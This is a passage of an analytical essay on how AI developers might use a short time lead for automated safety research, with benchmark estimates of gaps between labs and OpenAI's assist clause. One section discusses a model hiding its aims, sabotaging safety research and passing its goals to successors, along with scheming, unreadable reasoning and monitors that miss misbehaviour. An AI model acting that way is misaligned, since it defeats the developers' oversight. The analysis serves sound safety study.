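| 100% | 10 months | 100 months |
| 90% | 5.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 80% | 3.6 months | 4.8 months |
| 50% | 1.8 months | 2.0 months |

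If a fifth of the work can't be sped up, a month of delay gives at most five months' worth of research, no matter how fast the AI is. A company in that position gains more from shortening the slow fifth than from getting a faster model. It could do some of this in advance, for example by preparing experiments and agreeing on what evidence it will accept.

Human judgement may be the hardest part to shorten. In OpenBrain's strategy, people have to read the reports and argue about them because they don't fully trust the AI. If each major decision takes them a week, they can make about four in a month, however many results the AI produces. The roadmap predicts that this will become the main limit. It argues that models beyond the pausing point probably wouldn't give a company more usable research, since the company would have to hold each model back until people understood what it had done.

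Aschenbrenner is also unsure that automated safety research can keep pace with automated work on capability. An AI working to improve a model can usually measure its success on a test, while safety researchers have fewer measures they can trust. An international race would add pressure to put capability first. He doesn't expect AI to replace the people who make the final decisions.

Commercial incentives partly answer this worry, because many commercially valuable tasks are also hard to check and companies have a strong incentive to get AI to do them well. The difficulty of checking work might also slow down automated research on capability. But neither helps much if AI becomes good at easily measured work first and a company uses up its lead before AI improves at the rest.

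### Relying on the model under suspicion

A more basic objection is that the AI doing the research may be the one that needs fixing. A company that pauses because it suspects its model of deceiving people cannot simply trust that model's research on how to prevent deception. If the model is sabotaging the work, a tenfold speed-up gives the company ten months' worth of research that it can't rely on. The model could also interfere with the training of its successor to give it the same aims.

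Aschenbrenner himself points out that developers would not know whether the AI systems were being honest about their findings. He hopes that checking work is easier than producing it. A scientist may need months or years to write a paper that another can judge in a few hours, although fraud takes longer to detect. He concedes that a much weaker judge will still miss things. GPT-2, for instance, could not reliably detect misbehavior by GPT-4.

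OpenBrain starts with Safer-1, a model whose reasoning people can read. If that written reasoning accurately records how Safer-1 reached its conclusions, people do not have to trust its motives. But Aschenbrenner expects models to stop reasoning in English by the end of the intelligence explosion, because other ways of thinking will be more efficient. If he is right, a company would have to do its most important checking before then, or give up some capability to keep the model's reasoning readable.

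Later models do more research in a month, but people can verify less of it. The best time to pause is therefore when models can do the most research that people can check, which may be before AI labour is at its fastest. This weighs against the advice to save the lead for the most capable models.

The roadmap treats scheming, in which a model hides its aims while working against its developers, as a serious danger from the end of the preparation phase. A model only has to be useful and under control to do supervised research, but before the handover the company must be confident that it will design trustworthy successors and make sound strategic decisions without people checking them. Most of the pause would be spent getting from the lower standard to the higher one.

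### When the lead runs out

Under Plan C, the pause ends when the company hands management of AI development to its AI systems. These systems then do nearly all the work of building their successors, handle competitors, and make strategic decisions. According to the roadmap, the company should keep some of its lead for this stage, because the AI systems will also need time to proceed carefully. A company with a six-month lead therefore can't use all six months before the handover.

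The leader's rivals will still be building their own models, and the roadmap outlines four ways to deal with them: give them the leader's safety methods, stay ahead of them permanently, persuade governments to regulate them, or sabotage them. Giving methods away works only if they slow development very little, because a company in a hurry will otherwise turn them down. Staying ahead becomes harder if the leader spends a lot of time and resources on safety and its rivals do not. Regulation needs political support, which Plan C lacks by definition. Sabotage, in the roadmap, extends to hacking competitors or even taking over the world.

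The AI systems would largely choose between these. According to the roadmap, people inside the company no longer need an overall strategy after the handover. So this plan does describe what happens once the lead is used up, but much of the description amounts to trusting AI to work it out.

The draft also considers a company that stops improving its models and lets its rivals overtake it. The company could put all its resources into safety research and offer the results to whoever takes the lead, which would also show governments that it was serious about the danger. This option needs no margin, because the company does not try to stay ahead. The roadmap predicts that chief executives will resist it and acknowledges that the new leader might not use the research successfully.

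Aschenbrenner's plan ends with a treaty. Once it is clear that the United States will win, it would offer China a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology. He models this on the agreement under which countries received help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for not developing nuclear weapons.

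He doubts that any treaty would hold in a close race, since either side could break it and gain a decisive advantage within months. The American lead therefore has to allow time for the safety work and still be large enough afterwards to convince China that it can't win. By his figures, a two-year lead might be enough for both. An eight-month lead would cover the six-month delay but leave only two months, which is the gap he considers too small for safety.

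OpenBrain's slowdown also ends in a deal between the American and Chinese governments, which their AI systems help negotiate. Clymer gives Magma three acceptable endings: AI that is safer and wiser than human experts takes over the company's work, developers agree on a joint pause, or the company shuts itself down, which leaves its rivals free to continue.

Under the ten-year plan in *AI 2040*, if the agreement between the two countries breaks down, they destroy the computing power built since the agreement began, so that neither can use it to race ahead. One way to do this is a kill switch controlled by each country's rival. Greenblatt's Plan D has nothing comparable, because a small safety team has no authority over what its own company does next, let alone over its rivals.

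Such detail has been rare in public. *What's the short timeline plan?* complained that few people had published detailed plans for the possibility that AI could replace a top researcher by 2027. A company that waited until its AI could do this before making a plan would use up some of its lead deciding how to use it.

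## How far apart the developers have been

The plans in the previous section assume leads of one month to three years. Most public evidence about the actual gaps comes from benchmark scores, which have to be converted into months.

### From points to months

The Epoch Capabilities Index can compare models that have not all taken the same tests. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, it uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers also use. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time, so 60% on a hard benchmark can count for more than 80% on an easy one. The index fixes its scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

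The conversion to months depends on how fast the best score rises. Epoch AI found that it had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Another analysis by Epoch AI starts in April 2024 and gives about 15 points a year, up from about eight before that. A gap in months is then

12 × (gap in points) / (points per year).

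OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came out within days of each other in early September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee scores Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. That two-point gap equals 1.7 months of progress at 14 points a year, or 1.6 months at 15.

The measurement error is larger than that gap. Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for most scores. The intervals for the two best models in its data of 1 September, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, are each about six points wide, which is equivalent to five months of progress. If Astra and Fable 5.1 have similar intervals and their errors are independent, the true gap could be anything from Anthropic leading by two months to OpenAI leading by five and a half. That range is probably too wide, because some of the error affects all models alike and cancels out in a comparison.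 Even so, the scores aren't precise enough to establish which company was ahead.

A revision of the index can also change who is first. In data that Epoch AI published earlier in the summer, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. By September, Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead. Epoch AI explains that it fits all the scores together, so a new result for one model can slightly change the scores of others. Epoch also changes which benchmarks the index includes. Bogaart and colleagues reported in July 2026 that it had just added seven.

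A second way to convert scores to months is to look up when the leaders first reached the follower's score. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026. The first American model to score at least that much was GPT-5.4 Pro, 4.4 months earlier. Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind the best American model when it came out, which the first method also converts to 4.4 months. The look-up method doesn't assume steady progress, but a follower that falls a fraction of a point short doesn't count as having caught up until its next model.

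### Turnover at the top

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that no later model had led for as long, with OpenAI's o1 coming closest at a little over three months. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

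The leading company changes less often than the leading model, because a company often replaces its own model at the top. The September data from Epoch AI contain 17 new leaders from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, but first place passed to a different company only nine times. Between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI led for three periods of about six to seven months each, separated by Google's leads of 16 days in spring 2025 and 23 days that autumn.

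A long stay in first place does not require a long lead, though. A company that releases a better model every month could stay on top for years with a lead of five weeks. What the safety plans need to know is how long a rival takes to match a particular model, and the same data give an answer for models on sale:

| Model | Release | Score | First model from another company to match it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
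| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 126.2 | Claude 3 Opus | 11.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 130.0 | o1-mini and o1-preview | 2.8 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | 144.6 | o3 | 0.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 |
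| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 |

The median lead was three months for the 16 models that took first place from February 2024 to April 2026, including some that are not in the table. The longest lead was o3's, at seven months. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out in July 2025 and scored only 0.15 points less than o3. If it had made up that difference, o3's lead would have been under three months.

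GPT-4's lead was long partly because the whole field was moving slowly. In 2023, the best model from another company was about five points behind it. Closing that gap would take ten months at six points a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for models without reasoning, but a little over four months at the later rate of 14 points a year. A developer today would need more than twice GPT-4's lead in points to have the same lead in months.

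### The ranking at the end of 2026

Google's position changed most in the autumn of 2026. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second on its Intelligence Index. Meta came third, followed by SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok), the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, and Google in seventh place. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, led the index until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with a score of 65, PYMNTS reported.

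Fable 5.2 was alone at the top only briefly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after it, according to the release dates in TecAdmin. Astra matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index and trailed it by three points on Artificial Analysis's index, according to the AI commentator Zvi in *AI #195*. That lead depended on how much computing power the model was set to use on each question. Fable 5.2 led at its maximum setting, but at the next setting down the leading models tied at 62, Zvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

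In early December, GPT-6.2 Astra was still the newest frontier model, according to Zvi's *AI #197*. Freedom Bunker reported that Google said Gemini 4 Neon, the last of its four models, ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index for coding agents. So the year ended with OpenAI and Anthropic level on one general index, Anthropic slightly ahead on another, and Google claiming the lead in coding.

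### Open-weight and Chinese models

Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, so people often use the lag of open-weight models to estimate how far behind China is. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points.

These two averages don't agree well, since eight points is nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate. Dates in Epoch AI's September data also imply longer lags for three of the year's strongest open-weight models: 5.7 months for Kimi K2.5 in January, 5.0 for Kimi K2.6 in April and 6.9 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June. Four months may therefore be a low estimate. For cybersecurity alone, Mantell and Stewart's figure for October was six to seven months.

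The open-weight lag measures how soon an ability becomes available to anyone who can download a model, including people who want to remove its safeguards, so it matters a great deal for misuse. It is a poorer guide to what the best Chinese developers can do, because some of them keep their strongest models closed. In May 2026 the best Chinese model on the index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which customers could use only through Alibaba's service.

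Counting closed and open models together, six Chinese models set a new national record on the index between January and August 2026. The last column gives the time since an American model had first reached the same score:

| Chinese model | Release | Score | First American model at that score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | March 2026 | 149.4 | GPT-5 | 7.8 |
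| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |

The median lag is 5.1 months, but each figure is measured on the day of a Chinese release, when the lag is shortest. The lag then grows until the next Chinese record. Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind the American frontier when it came out. Astra's release seven weeks later widened the gap to about 8.7 points, or 7.4 months, which could happen even if Chinese developers were working as fast as before. Someone could therefore get a short lag by measuring just after a Chinese release, or a long one by waiting for an American release.

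A developer behind the frontier can underestimate the gap. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). But DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.2 on Epoch's index, a level GPT-5 had passed eight and a half months earlier.

In November 2026 Amodei estimated that the gap between American frontier companies rarely exceeds a few months, and that Chinese models rarely trail them by more than six months to a year, as Freedom Bunker paraphrases him. Both figures are upper limits, so the typical gap could be much smaller, and the index data fit his statement comfortably. Amodei knows his own company's unreleased models but not his rivals'. He also had an interest in the gaps looking small, because he was defending a six-week delay that he called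 "very substantial", and the closer his American rivals are, the greater the sacrifice that delay appears to be.

Six weeks of progress adds only 1.6 points on Epoch's index, so outsiders can't see a delay of that length in the scores, even though it is long enough to matter to Anthropic.

### Which way the errors run

Rankings cover only released models, not those that companies are still developing or holding back. Google rose from seventh place to first in about two months, much less time than developers usually need to build a new generation of models, so it was probably already well advanced with Gemini 4 in early September, when its ranking was low. A lead measured on released models understates the real lead if the leader is holding back more than its rivals, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and overstates it if the rivals are holding back more.

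Outsiders can rarely correct for this. According to *Epoch AI*, Anthropic scores models on its own version of the index, but most of its tests are internal, so the results are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

Unreleased models also affect how a gap in points converts to months. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

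If the frontier now moves at 28 points a year instead of 14, the two points between Astra and Fable 5.1 equal less than a month of progress. Released models also show some sign of this faster pace. Epoch AI's trend line predicted a best score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, and Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that range.

Dividing the gap in points by an outdated rate of progress gives a longer time than has passed since the leader was at the follower's level. Whether it also overstates the lead depends on how fast the follower now works. If AI speeds up research only at the leading company, a rival still needs the full 1.7 months to make up two points, but a rival that speeds up as much as the leader needs half as long.

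Old benchmarks make the leaders look closer together than they are. In item response theory, a model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve as its ability rises. On a standard curve, the first unit of ability above a benchmark's difficulty raises the score from 50% to 73%, while the fourth raises it only from 95% to 98%. Two models near the top of such a test can differ substantially in ability but score only three percentage points apart, a gap that one faulty question could hide. Epoch reduces the problem by adding harder tests, but this changes what the index measures.

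Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that this leads it to overestimate some models and mentions evidence of the practice among open-weight models. If followers do this more than leaders, they are further behind than their scores indicate. Epoch runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards. This guards against companies reporting only their best results, but not against models trained for the test.

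High scores also don't guarantee that a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A developer could therefore lead on the index by several months without yet having the AI researcher that the plans in the previous section rely on.

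A single index also hides differences between fields, so it can overstate or understate a developer's lead in any one of them. In September, Lee calculated separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. OpenAI's Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 against 167 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If software scores rise at the same rate as the overall index, Anthropic was two and a half months ahead in software engineering, while OpenAI was 1.7 months ahead overall. The software figure is probably more relevant to a plan that uses AI to do AI research.

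The newer models show the same pattern. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%, Fable 5.2 51.4% and the original GPT-6 Astra 41.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On a software engineering test, Fable 5.2 came first of the three and Carbon last. TecAdmin cautions that such figures come from the companies themselves, although Anthropic's own table puts Fable behind Google's Carbon on AutomationBench.

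Cost also matters if the leader plans to use AI labour for safety work. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis found that Astra matched Fable 5.1's score on its general index at about 40% of the cost. A safety team could therefore run about two and a half times as many tasks on Astra for the same money, an advantage the index scores don't reflect.

### Measured gaps and assumed leads

The median lead of three months between companies is near the bottom of the two to nine months that Greenblatt allows a leading company in Plan C, and it equals the shortest lead OpenBrain has at the start of *AI 2027*. If a company used the whole lead for safety research, and its AI systems made that research ten times as fast, it would get at most two and a half years' worth done.

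Only GPT-4 has had a lead close to a year, and progress was less than half as fast then. Since then, no single company's model has led by more than about seven months. Aschenbrenner's six-month halt would have lasted longer than all of those later leads except o3's. A difference of 0.15 points could have cut o3's lead by more than half.

The American lead over China falls even further short of what the plans needed, which was two years for Aschenbrenner and one to three years for Greenblatt's Plan B. Chinese developers set their records in 2026 four to eight months after American ones had reached the same level. In most cases, a six-month halt would more than use up such a lead unless it also slowed China down. The true lead could be longer because of hidden models and training for benchmarks, but even twice the median of 5.1 months would be less than a year.

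## OpenAI's promise to assist a rival that gets close first

A leader that is only three months ahead would have more time if its closest rival stopped racing and joined it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a rival that met certain conditions and start assisting it. This promise is often called the assist clause, or the stop-and-assist commitment.

OpenAI feared that the late stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

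The promise followed from OpenAI's mission, which was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI said it would consider that mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve it. *An Open Letter* (2025) quotes an earlier remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The letter was published by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees who opposed the company's plans to restructure.

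### The conditions, word by word

OpenAI did not define "value-aligned". The term most naturally describes a project that also wants AGI to benefit everyone, but a company can say it wants that without meaning it. "Safety-conscious" is just as vague, because it describes an attitude rather than a standard developers must meet.

The promise covers only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project, which could exclude the rival most likely to win. When Sam Altman and others were planning OpenAI in 2015, they worried mainly about Google. Altman wrote that year that it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". If OpenAI still held that view when Google came close to AGI, the promise would not require OpenAI to help.

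"Comes close" is the only condition with a number attached, and OpenAI wrote only that a typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Two years would leave time to negotiate and move staff. But one expert could estimate the chance at 40% and another at 60% from the same evidence.

"Before we do" could mean that the rival is close to AGI while OpenAI is not, or only that the rival is likely to finish first. If the rival is three months ahead and both companies are making steady progress, the clause applies for about three months under the first reading, until OpenAI is close as well. Under the second, it applies until one of them finishes.

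"Stop competing" could mean shutting down products, ending the training of frontier models, or merely giving up the attempt to reach AGI first. The promise covers only competition with the project OpenAI assists, so OpenAI could keep competing with everyone else. "Assisting" could mean providing money, chips, staff, research or safety testing. OpenAI left all this to case-by-case agreements, so the rival would have to agree too, and it might not want to show its best model to a recent competitor.

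The charter doesn't specify who judges whether these conditions are met. By default, OpenAI's directors and managers would decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, when they had the most to lose by saying yes.

### How much time it would add

The time gained depends on how far behind the third-place developer is. Suppose developer A is in the lead, B is two months behind it and C is three months behind it. If B gives up its chance of winning and joins A, C becomes the closest rival. A's lead then grows from two months to three, plus whatever time their pooled resources add.

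Without pooling, the gain always equals the gap between the second developer and the third. With only two contenders, there is no third, so the leader can take as long as it needs, at least until a newcomer appears. With five contenders, the third is usually close behind the second.

The race model described earlier shows how quickly the benefit shrinks. If n developers are scattered at random over a range of six months, the average gap between neighbours is 6/(n + 1) months. The table uses the earlier example in which complete safety takes 12 months and enmity is 0.5, and it treats the average gaps as the actual ones:

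| Developers | Lead at first | Lead after the second joins the first | Chance of disaster at first | Chance of disaster afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 months | No rival left | 67% | 0% |
| 3 | 1.5 months | 3 months | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 1 month | 2 months | 83% | 67% |

With five developers, the leader's time doubles but is still only a third of the six months it would need to choose complete safety.

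The promise also adds to the lead only if OpenAI is in second place. If OpenAI were C in the example, A's lead over B would still be two months after OpenAI joined A. In November 2026, Google's best model was close to those of both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if OpenAI had joined Anthropic, the two companies would still have had little time to spare.

Pooled resources could matter more than the extra month. Suppose B's researchers and chips double the amount of safety research that A can do. A's lead would then grow from two months, enough for two months of research, to three months, enough for six months' worth at its old rate. If the combined company instead used the resources to build stronger models faster, it would extend its lead over C but reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Combining the companies would also take time, and a month spent moving staff and giving them access to code would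 cancel out the month gained.

The clause could help even before it took effect. A leader that trusted its closest rival to join it would have less reason to hurry, and a developer that wanted help would have a reason to show that it was careful. But the clause could also give developers a reason to hurry, since they could expect help once they were close to AGI.

OpenAI's promise binds only OpenAI. If every developer had made the same promise, each trailing developer that joined the leader would leave it with one fewer rival, and the number of contenders would matter much less.

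### Whether a rival has met the conditions

OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to combining in November 2023. After dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about taking Altman's place and merging the two companies, according to press reports at the time. Amodei declined.

The clause did not call for that merger, because it applies when a rival gets close first, and OpenAI was ahead at the time. The approach also came out of a leadership crisis at OpenAI, not a forecast that Anthropic was about to build AGI. But Amodei's refusal shows that one company cannot carry out such a plan alone.

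Altman's forecasts later came near the two-year trigger. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and that "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term". Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029. If "probably" means more likely than not, and Altman still holds that view in January 2027, he will be predicting AGI within two years.

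However, Altman was talking about AGI built by anyone, while the clause is about one project. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone builds AGI within two years, and three companies are equally likely to be first. Each has a 20% chance of being first, so none passes 50%. If "success" means building AGI at all, even in second or third place, all three might pass 50%, because companies a few months apart will probably succeed or fail together. But OpenAI would then be as close as its rivals. When developers are nearly level, no single rival stands out for OpenAI to assist under either interpretation.

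Of OpenAI's rivals, Anthropic has the best case for having met the conditions in 2026. It came first in some rankings that autumn, and Amodei said it had been months ahead while it held back Mythos. Its delays to training and release are better evidence that it was safety-conscious than a statement of values would be. Given Altman's forecast as well, one could argue that a careful rival was close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI.

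Timing is a weak point in this case, because the leading developer has changed so often. If a lead of a few weeks were enough to trigger the promise, OpenAI might have had to join a rival and leave again several times. Anthropic's lead with Mythos could have been long enough to count, but OpenAI had no way to measure it.

The two companies also did not behave like partners. Their rivalry may have hastened the generative AI boom, according to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026). Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the deep split between them for a race towards ever more powerful models, the kind of race the clause was supposed to prevent.

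OpenAI and two of its rivals did begin to cooperate on a smaller scale. In September 2026, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). This work may count as assistance, but all three companies kept competing.

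### Obstacles to carrying it out

A common objection is that AGI has no agreed definition. The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" leaves open which work counts and how to measure it. OpenAI had to be more precise in its contracts with Microsoft, because Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how that test changed. Under a 2023 agreement, AGI reportedly meant systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would check any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. On 27 April 2026, they announced new terms under which payments no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress. Willison took this as the end of the AGI provision.

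Although AGI has no agreed definition, OpenAI settled on a test and a judge when a business partner needed them. It could ask a similar panel to assess a rival, but that panel would have a harder job because it would have to predict AGI up to two years in advance and would need access to the rival's unreleased models.

Judging whether a rival is value-aligned is even harder. Outside experts can test a model for dangerous abilities, but no standard test shows whether a company will use AGI for everyone's benefit. If the rival were Anthropic, OpenAI's managers would be judging a company founded by people who had left OpenAI. Anthropic would also have to decide whether it trusted OpenAI enough to accept its help.

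Competition law is another obstacle. Such laws exist to prevent agreements in which one company stops competing with another, and good intentions may not excuse them. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected a professional engineering association's argument that competition on price would endanger public safety. OpenAI could stop competing without an agreement, but its charter provides for agreements, and most forms of assistance need one. Competition authorities would review a full merger.

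OpenAI's investors would lose money if it stopped competing. But when OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that all investors and employees had signed agreements putting the charter first, even at the expense of their financial stake. The arm's operating agreement also put the charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit, according to a later letter by Not For Private Gain. Anyone who invested on those terms had accepted that OpenAI might help a competitor.

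The terms changed in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public benefit as well as profit. Under an agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), its directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. They therefore could not refuse to help a rival because investors would lose money if helping is a safety decision, but they would have to consider those losses if it is ordinary business strategy. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in September.

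The same agreement lets a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent halt the release of models. This power could help with the promise to stop competing, but the agreement mentions no power to make the company assist a rival.

Keeping the promise would also cost far more now than in 2018. OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations as a nonprofit, but by September 2026 the nonprofit's shares in the company were worth close to $200 billion. The nonprofit will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warns that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution might serve the public better.

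### Left out in 2026, but not repealed

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, lists five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not include the promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it.

In the nearest passage, under resilience, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This suits a close race better than the assist clause does, because nobody has to decide who is ahead and no company has to give up its own project. But Altman only says he expects this to happen, and doesn't specify what would trigger it or commit OpenAI to stopping.

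He does not mention the clause or explain why he left it out. Under adaptability, he promises that OpenAI will be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change".

Press coverage described a broader change in emphasis. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shifted its focus from the long-term risks of AGI towards the effects AI was already having on society. Euronews (2026) contrasted the 2018 language about building AGI safely with the newer idea that society must learn to deal with each level of capability in turn.

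Altman's first principle may explain the omission. He opposes a future in which a few companies control superintelligence, and a merger of the two leading developers would put more power in fewer hands. However, The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that he focuses on giving people access to AGI rather than on having a variety of competing providers. The 2018 charter contained both the assist clause and a pledge not to concentrate power unduly, so OpenAI evidently once thought it could keep both promises.

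Leaving a promise out of a new document does not cancel it. Altman did not say that his principles replaced the charter, and OpenAI's website still carried the charter, including the clause, on 24 June 2026.

OpenAI had also made commitments about the charter to two states during its restructuring. It agreed with California that the new corporation would publish the charter, which describes the principles it will use to pursue its mission. That agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing. Delaware required the corporation to use the charter's principles, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office calling the charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

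It is less clear that either state could force OpenAI to help a rival. Not For Private Gain concluded that the restructuring had recommitted OpenAI to the clause, but that the clause can be legally binding only if it is in the corporation's certificate of incorporation. It is not in the certificate. The agreement requires OpenAI to give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the mission stated in that certificate, but sets no notice period for changes to the 2018 charter. It identifies the charter by its web address, so it is unclear whether OpenAI may edit the text published there.

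Openly repealing the clause could therefore lead to a dispute with California or Delaware, while OpenAI can leave it on its website without preparing to carry it out. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked the company to disclose any information on how it would carry out the promise. The group asked again in September 2026, shortly before OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was due, and also asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to the clause.

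## Staying at the frontier to influence how others behave

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also gave itself a reason never to fall far behind. To deal with AGI's effects on society, OpenAI wrote, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Several people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 and built their strategy on a similar idea. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

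1. Safety research needs the strongest models.
2. Governments and rival developers listen most to the companies that build those models.
3. When one of these companies adopts a good practice, others copy it.
4. A careful developer therefore reduces risk more by being at or near the frontier than by staying away.

### What a place at the frontier offers

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why safety research needs strong models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which models argue with each other to help a person judge an answer. Researchers also need to learn how a method's results change as models grow. Anthropic expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

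Open-weight models have since weakened this case. Researchers can study a model only a few months behind the best closed ones without helping to build a stronger one. The delay still matters if a problem appears first in the newest models, and outsiders can't rerun a frontier company's training to trace a fault. Anthropic also wanted to be able to put new safety methods into real systems quickly. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, treats access to frontier technology as a condition of the company's safety work. Anthropic could lose that access by running short of computing power or failing at a major training run.

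Frontier companies get a hearing from governments. *Inside Anthropic* (Perrigo, 2024) describes Amodei arriving late for an interview because he had been on the phone with a senior government official. Amodei had testified before US senators the previous summer. But Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to the danger, and OpenAI released ChatGPT while Anthropic was holding back a similar system. In its review of what its safety policy had achieved, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that governments had acted slowly and that politicians had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.

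Matuschak objected early on to the claim that others copy good practices. Anthropic had not explained, according to Matuschak's *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, why other developers would pay attention to its published safety work or how it would resist its own incentives to accelerate.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei explains that the race to the top means using market-like pressure to spread responsible practices, not hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

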